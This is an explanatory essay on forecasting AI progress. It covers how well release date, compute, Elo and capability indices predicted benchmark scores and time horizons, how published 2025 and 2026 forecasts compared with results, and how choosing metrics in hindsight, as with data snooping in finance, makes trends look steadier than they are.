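The best method for forecasting frontier models used the release date to predict the principal component, and the principal component to predict the result. In a separate test on all models, not just the frontier, release date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for the Elo rating and 6.8 for the principal component. Both can be true because companies release strong and weak models in the same month, so the date is a poor guide to a particular model's performance but can still be a good guide to that of the best model available.

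These errors are hard to judge because the paper doesn't compare them with those of a "no change" forecast. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, in which the frontier may barely have moved. Each period also had few frontier models, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 means little.

Performance on single benchmarks has been harder to predict. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, found that compute could predict a model's overall performance but not its performance on individual tasks. Averaging helps because a sudden improvement on one task has little effect on the average of many. Ho and colleagues, also citing Owen, say that forecasts are especially poor before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Wagenvoort's simulated S-curves had the same problem because the early data did not show where the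 ceiling was.

Pretraining loss has ranked models from different developers poorly. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured the loss of 18 reasoning models on ordinary web text and compared it with their scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that loss ranked the models exactly as the benchmarks did. A measure based on how well each model predicted the steps of expert solutions reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to tune it. Neither figure tests forecasts over time, but they suggest that the text on which a company measures loss matters a great deal, and OpenAI's published record uses only code.

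### From the index to the time horizon

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their stitched index predicts METR's time horizon better than a single benchmark does. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation among those models (R² = 0.85).

The test could not be run on 20 of the 38 benchmarks because, for each, fewer than five models had both a score and a time horizon. The median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. Six benchmarks beat the index, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index. FrontierMath's R² of 0.97, for example, came from about ten models.

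However, the researchers chose the 60% at random, not by date. Fitting a line to models from late 2024 and late 2025 and using it to predict one from the middle of 2025 is only interpolation. A forecaster has to predict models newer than any in the data, where the relationship may no longer hold.

METR later published time horizons for two new models, which allow a small test of the fitted formula. The formula gives the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability in the paper's units. With Epoch AI's scores converted to those units, it predicts about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 4.8 and 12 hours, so the predictions were 37% and 46% too low, though both fall inside METR's wide uncertainty intervals.

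Part of the second error may come from METR's change of task set, since the formula used horizons from the old set. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets and found that a doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from just above 2 to 2.6. A forecast that was exactly right for the old set would therefore look too low for strong models on the new one.

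A similar test of whether training compute predicts the time horizon is barely possible, because only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate. The sample isn't a complete list of models, but the missing data isn't random, because it depends on which companies disclose their compute and which models METR tests.

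### Forecasts made in advance

Hindsight can always affect a retrospective test, because the researchers already know the results when they design it. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026. They based them on release date and Elo rating, which was their second-best method, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models.

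A few weeks earlier, the website AI Digest had begun asking people to predict scores on some of the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on the answers of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Median in the survey | Result at the end of 2025 |
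|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On all three benchmarks, both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach that level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it by the end of 2025, though the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The researchers had warned that their method might underestimate progress because it didn't account for reasoning models. Survey respondents could take those models into account, and their median forecast was almost exactly right.

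Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues used an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, but Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and only 87% had been solved by at least one model it had run. A lower ceiling would have reduced the forecast but probably not removed the whole error, since the best single model was still well below 87%.

Forecasts of Cybench scores, by contrast, were too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' explanations and found that some had not extended the existing trend at all, while others expected companies to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny of their models' hacking ability. People forecasting published scores therefore also have to predict whether anyone will publish them.

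Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews predictions by superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests), AI experts, the public and Todd. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% at the end of 2025.

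Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A better scale would not have been enough to produce an accurate forecast. The best FrontierMath score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%, and it was 40.7% a year later. A straight line in log-odds from o3's score to the end of 2025 predicts 54% for September 2026. Starting the line from the 2% of a few weeks earlier predicts 89%, which is close to the true figure. Todd's forecast came before the 2025 result, so neither line was available then, but the difference shows how much a forecast depends on whether the jump to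 reasoning models is counted as part of the trend.

FrontierMath was also a better guide to mathematical research than Todd had assumed. Its problems have known answers, and Todd expected a larger gap between solving them and having new insights. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions with a prize for each) by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected this to take until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

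Revenue forecasts were also too low. The median answer in the AI Digest survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. One cause was the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by December 2024. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling the corrected baseline gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

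Revenue beat forecasts again the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

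Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Forecasters can therefore underestimate a metric while overestimating its consequences, and their record on benchmarks is of little help in correcting forecasts of anything else.

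The many forecasts that were too low are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of them cover 2025 and 2026, when the same faster trend pushed up every capability metric and probably revenue too. Adding a fixed amount to every prediction now would assume that such surprises will continue. Todd instead switched to the faster trend and a log scale by the end of 2025, and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

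The table shows each metric's record, including results from earlier sections. The errors come from forecasts that extrapolated the metric itself or predicted its value.

| Metric | Ceiling | Length of record | Tested how | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None fixed, but money and chips limit it | Since 1959 | Extending the 2018 trend to 2023, and a later trend to mid-2025 | About 4,500 times too high, then about right |
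| Pretraining loss | Cannot fall below zero | OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 | Extending the rate before 2026 to late 2026, with hindsight | Too little progress |
| Single benchmark | 100%, or less if questions contain errors | Usually one to three years | Expanding windows on 38 models, and published forecasts for 2025 and 2026 | Mostly too low, but too high on SWE-bench Verified |
| ECI | None | Since 2023 | Expanding windows, and published forecasts for November 2026 | Too low by 6 or 7 points |
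| METR time horizon | None in principle, but it needs ever longer tasks | Since 2019 | Expanding windows, and published forecasts for 2026 | Mostly too low |
| Revenue | The size of the economy | A few years | Published forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026 | Mostly too low, by nearly half for 2025 |

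## How choosing the metric afterwards makes a trend look steadier

Forecasters still use every metric in that table, but they have stopped plotting many others, including processor clock speeds and MMLU scores, because those trends ended. Anyone who judges extrapolation by the metrics in current use is therefore looking mostly at trends that have lasted.

Hindsight selection means choosing a metric, a scale or a start date after seeing which one gives a smooth trend. That smoothness is weak evidence that the trend will last, because the forecaster would have shown a different chart if this one had been rough. This can happen without dishonesty, because people reprint charts whose trends have continued, and someone who picks one for a talk may never have seen the charts whose trends broke.

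Economists call a closely related problem data snooping. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, defines it as using the same data more than once to draw conclusions or choose a model. White considers it practically unavoidable with data collected over time, because there is usually only one history to study. Unlike a drug trial, AI progress since 2019 can't be repeated to see whether it would follow the same trend.

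### Five places where hindsight enters

- **The quantity.** Computation per dollar kept rising through every change of hardware, while the top speed of human travel has not risen since 1969. Forecasters who want to show that envelopes last usually cite computing.
- **The scale.** A forecaster who wants a straight line can often find an axis that gives one, as log-odds did for the four benchmark scores in the earlier example.
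- **The start date.** METR's doubling times imply that time horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year since 2019, 6.9-fold since 2023 and 17-fold since 2024.
- **The systems that count.** Epoch AI could write its rule for separating reasoning models from the rest only after they had appeared.
- **The test.** METR's second task set made the past trend steeper.

A forecaster with five quantities, three scales, four start dates, three rules for which systems to include and two versions of the tests can draw 360 charts. Most would look alike, so they count as far fewer than 360 separate attempts, but the forecaster still has many chances to get a straight line by luck.

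Choosing a trend's breakpoint to fit an explanation can add to the problem. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion of why time horizons began to grow faster, one commenter suggested that readers could safely move the breakpoint to as late as mid-2024 if that better fit what they knew about AI training. The later date may be right, but it isn't evidence for an explanation it was chosen to fit.

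Some metrics chosen in hindsight are still the right ones. For example, physicists had good reason to convert a collider's energy to its fixed-target equivalent. But the forecaster chose the metric already knowing the results, and nobody knows the results for the next five years.

### Thirty-two metrics and one survivor

Suppose a field followed 32 metrics, and each metric's trend had a 50% chance of breaking in any five-year period, however long it had lasted. On average, 16 trends would last five years and one would last 25. The chance that at least one would last 25 years is about 64%. A newcomer to the field would probably hear first about a trend that had lasted.

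The newcomer might then apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a short record. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of success next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The trend has survived five periods out of five, so the rule gives it a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, of lasting five more years, but the true chance is 1 in 2.

The rule fails here because it assumes that someone picked the metric before watching how it did. If the newcomer's predecessor had named this metric 25 years earlier, five survivals out of five would have been strong evidence that the trend had a better than even chance of surviving each period. But when people pick a metric because it survived, its perfect record is guaranteed.

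Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, shares this weakness. With the time horizon trend counted from 2019, the rule gave it a 22% chance of ending within two years. However, METR introduced the metric in March 2025, after seeing that the trend had held for the previous six years. Counting only the 21 months from then to December 2026 would give a chance of 53%.

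A defender of long trends can reply that surviving metrics are not a random sample, because some, such as computation per dollar, were less likely to break from the start. Suppose that half of the 32 metrics are durable, with a 90% chance of surviving each five-year period, and the rest are fragile, with a 50% chance. A durable metric has a 59% chance of lasting 25 years (0.9^5) and a fragile one has a 3% chance (0.5^5). A metric that has lasted is therefore durable with a probability of 0.59/(0.59 + 0.03), or 95%. Its chance of lasting five more years is

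0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88.

So the same record now justifies a forecast of 88%, slightly more than Laplace's rule gives. The forecast depends on how common durable metrics were in the first place.

| Share of metrics that are durable | Expected survivors out of 32 after 25 years | Chance that a survivor lasts five more years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 2 | 70% |
| Half | 10 | 88% |

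A surviving metric has the same perfect record in every row, so its record can't show which row applies, but the number of metrics that failed can. If none are durable, the 32 metrics start 62 five-year periods between them and survive 31, so Laplace's rule applied to the whole list gives a 32/64, or one-half, chance of surviving another period. If half are durable, the same calculation gives about 77%. That is too low for a metric that has already lasted 25 years, since most such metrics are durable, but it is well above one half.

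Nobody has a complete list of this kind for AI, so a forecaster has to guess which row applies. The five properties that make a metric safe to extend are reasons to think some metrics are durable, but forecasters identified those properties partly by looking at which trends had lasted.

### How large the effect is in finance

Finance has better measurements of the effect of choosing in hindsight. Investors can try thousands of rules on the same price history, and each new month adds data that nobody could have used to choose among them.

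If someone tests 32 worthless trading rules, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. White's reality check corrects for this in four steps:

1. List every rule that anyone tried, and choose a simple baseline.
2. Calculate how much each rule beat the baseline by, and keep the largest figure.
3. Create many artificial histories by joining stretches drawn at random from the real one, adjusted so that no rule has a true advantage.
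4. Record the best rule's lead in each artificial history, and see how often luck alone matches the real figure.

An ordinary test compares the best real result with a typical lucky result, but this check compares it with the best lucky results. It works only if the list in step 1 includes the failures. Sullivan, Timmermann and White, in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the check to rules that tell investors when to buy and sell from past prices. They expanded an earlier study's list of 26 rules to nearly 8,000 and used 100 years of daily figures for the Dow Jones Industrial Average. After the correction, some rules still beat the baseline over the earlier study's period, but the best one did not over the following ten years. A rule that passes the check can still fail later because the market has changed.

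In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how much published findings weaken, using 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which shares would earn more than others. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less once the period covered by the original study had ended, and 58% less once the study was published. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned about 0.74% before other investors could read about it and 0.42% afterwards.

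McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that selection by chance could explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors trading on what they had read. If the predictors had been pure luck, the returns should have disappeared almost entirely, so most of the original pattern was real. That is closer to the bottom row of the table above than to the top. Predictors with higher returns in the original studies also declined more after publication. Selection would produce this result, because the best-looking results tend to include the most luck, but so would traders rushing to the most profitable predictors.

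Predictors found by a mechanical search through accounting ratios have weakened about as much after their sample period as those from academic papers, so having a theory behind a predictor may not keep it from weakening.

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI. The finance studies compared dozens of predictors over many years, whereas Ge and colleagues had only 15 frontier models for their time horizon curves. Publication probably has the opposite effect in AI, too. Traders who learn about a profitable pattern tend to trade on it until the profit disappears, but AI developers who learn that customers watch a benchmark have a reason to train their models for it, which would keep that metric rising while its link to other abilities weakened.

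### One company's scores, several trends

An estimated growth rate can depend heavily on which systems count and where the trend changes. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its tests, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its AECI scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three dates for the change, one for each of its previous three models, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the change at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the change at Opus 4.6, because that later line covered only two months and depended almost entirely on one new model. Extended for a year, the two later lines would end up 39 points apart, nearly twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

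Anthropic also ignored models that did not raise the frontier, so Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview and which scored lower, had no effect on the ratio. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Counting only frontier models is standard, but here it left out a model that was almost back on the old line. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, and that its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks.

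METR drew a newer version of the graph with more models in November 2026. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) then redrew it several ways: without trend lines, with public models only, with only the Opus family, and with only the largest family at each date. dprkay worried that METR's lines framed the data too strongly, but did not accuse METR of anything improper.

dprkay expected a jump at Mythos, which belongs to a larger family than Opus, followed by a moderately faster trend. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, this pattern fitted well with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to speed up research, raised the ratio to 1.69.

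| Analysis | What counts | Later growth rate divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier models, change at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic | Frontier models, change at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| METR | Anthropic's public and internal models | 1.9 |
| METR | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay | No Sonnet models, jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay | The same, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

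Every ratio is above 1, so the evidence that progress sped up doesn't depend on any one of these choices. But the choices do affect the estimated size of the acceleration, which forecasters need to know.

Some subsets of models give trends that cannot both continue. dprkay found that recent scores rose by 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the smaller models may be catching up partly by learning from Mythos, which would make the steeper trend temporary. dprkay concludes that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before, as METR found, but that for much of 2026 it was more like 1.5 times as fast.

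The company leading a frontier can also change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration of the industry's ECI frontier was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the frontier for a while. The growth rate of Anthropic's models did not rise in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this account, each company's growth rate rose once, by about the same factor, and the frontier's growth rate did not double twice.

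nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's change was simply the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year after it reached OpenAI. METR's explanation, that AI now helps with research, would support a forecast of further acceleration much more strongly. Both explanations fit a single bend in one company's scores. A forecaster who chose Anthropic's models because they show the more recent bend would also be choosing the data on which the two are hardest to tell apart.

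Converting scores between scales can also make a jump disappear, as it did for Mythos on the public index. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the public estimate and Anthropic's started from the same data points, published by Anthropic, so neither was an independent check on the other.

### An audit of the public evidence

The Anthropic examples come from one company with a dense internal record. Costa examined the public record, using evidence available by 12 August 2026. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, but found that the data could not support the intended analysis without strong extra assumptions, and audited the data instead.

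Seven of the 62 systems have figures for both training compute and time horizon. A graph of one against the other can look smooth for those seven, but Costa says it can't show whether compute, better algorithms, better data or something else caused the improvement.

The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's second time horizon set supplies 52 of the 71 measurements (73%). Sixteen sources contributed, but Costa calculates that the mix is equivalent to only 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, all 52 measurements share that bias. Plotting them on several kinds of graph would not provide independent confirmation.

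Costa also compared METR's old and new task sets and found that each doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. This is a slope of 1.206 between the logarithms of the old and new horizons. If the slope were 1, the new set would multiply every horizon by the same amount and the growth rate would not change. Horizons on the old set have grown 4.6-fold a year since 2023. Applying the slope of 1.206 raises that to about 6.4-fold, which accounts for most of the rise to the 6.9-fold that METR reported on the new set.

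The relationship between scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends on the scale. Using six models that took both tests, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds, so the new test looks like the old one with its difficulty shifted. The slope is 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale, where the new test appears to spread the models about twice as far apart. A forecaster who picks the scale after seeing these numbers can report either a smooth continuation or a marked change.

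Comparing six or seven systems on both versions of a test reliably detects only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems, and so wants test designers to plan this overlap before they release a new version. Companies' private records may be far more complete than the public evidence.

### Remedies and their limits

Naming the metric in advance removes most of these choices. Costa recommends that a forecast state the exact target, the benchmark version, how the forecaster will link it to later versions, and which model, tools and computing budget count. The forecaster should also choose the method for scoring past forecasts before running it. Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast for the ECI, which gave a date, a value and an interval, is a small example.

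Registering forecasts in advance is a slow remedy, and it does not correct for past selection. Anyone who registers a forecast today has already seen which trends survived, so only later results can test their choice of metric. Benchmarks can also saturate before the forecast period ends. Someone who registered a ten-year forecast of MMLU in 2023 would already need a rule for replacing it, and a loosely written rule would let them pick the replacement with hindsight. And if 32 people each register a different metric, the press may later interview only the one whose trend held.

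**Reporting every specification**, meaning every reasonable combination of data and method, shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. METR did some of this in its assessment of Anthropic. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR researcher, found that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly left METR's time horizons inside their published intervals, which are very wide. Changing the set of tasks had a much larger effect.

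But a wide range of specifications can still leave out the one that matters, and specifications that use the same data will share its errors. They may also closely agree about the past and still give very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, fitted growth curves of several shapes to METR's data. The curves predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

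Confidential data weaken this remedy further. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that, before it had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Readers can tell from such disclosures that something is missing, but not whether it would have raised or lowered the estimate.

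Keeping a record of discarded metrics would show how many were tried, which is the count the 32-metric example needs. A research group could list every AI metric that anyone had seriously extrapolated, with the date of the first forecast and the date when the trend broke or the test saturated. Akhtar and colleagues' finding that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated provides part of this record. Farmer and Lafond reported removing 13 of 66 technologies, so readers can at least judge the size of that filter. The list would still omit metrics that someone plotted privately and dropped because the graph looked rough.

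Scoring a forecast against a baseline helps only if the baseline is hard enough to beat. For recent AI metrics, a forecast of no change is easy to beat, so a forecaster who claims that progress has sped up should also beat a forecast that extends the earlier trend.

Anthropic's system card describes a useful check on claims of a trend break. The company refitted its whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. If most had, a jump at Mythos would mean little. Hindsight may still affect the choice of benchmarks, because developers decide which old tests to keep running. There are also too few releases to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if none of eight past models had looked like a break, the true rate could be as high as about 30%.
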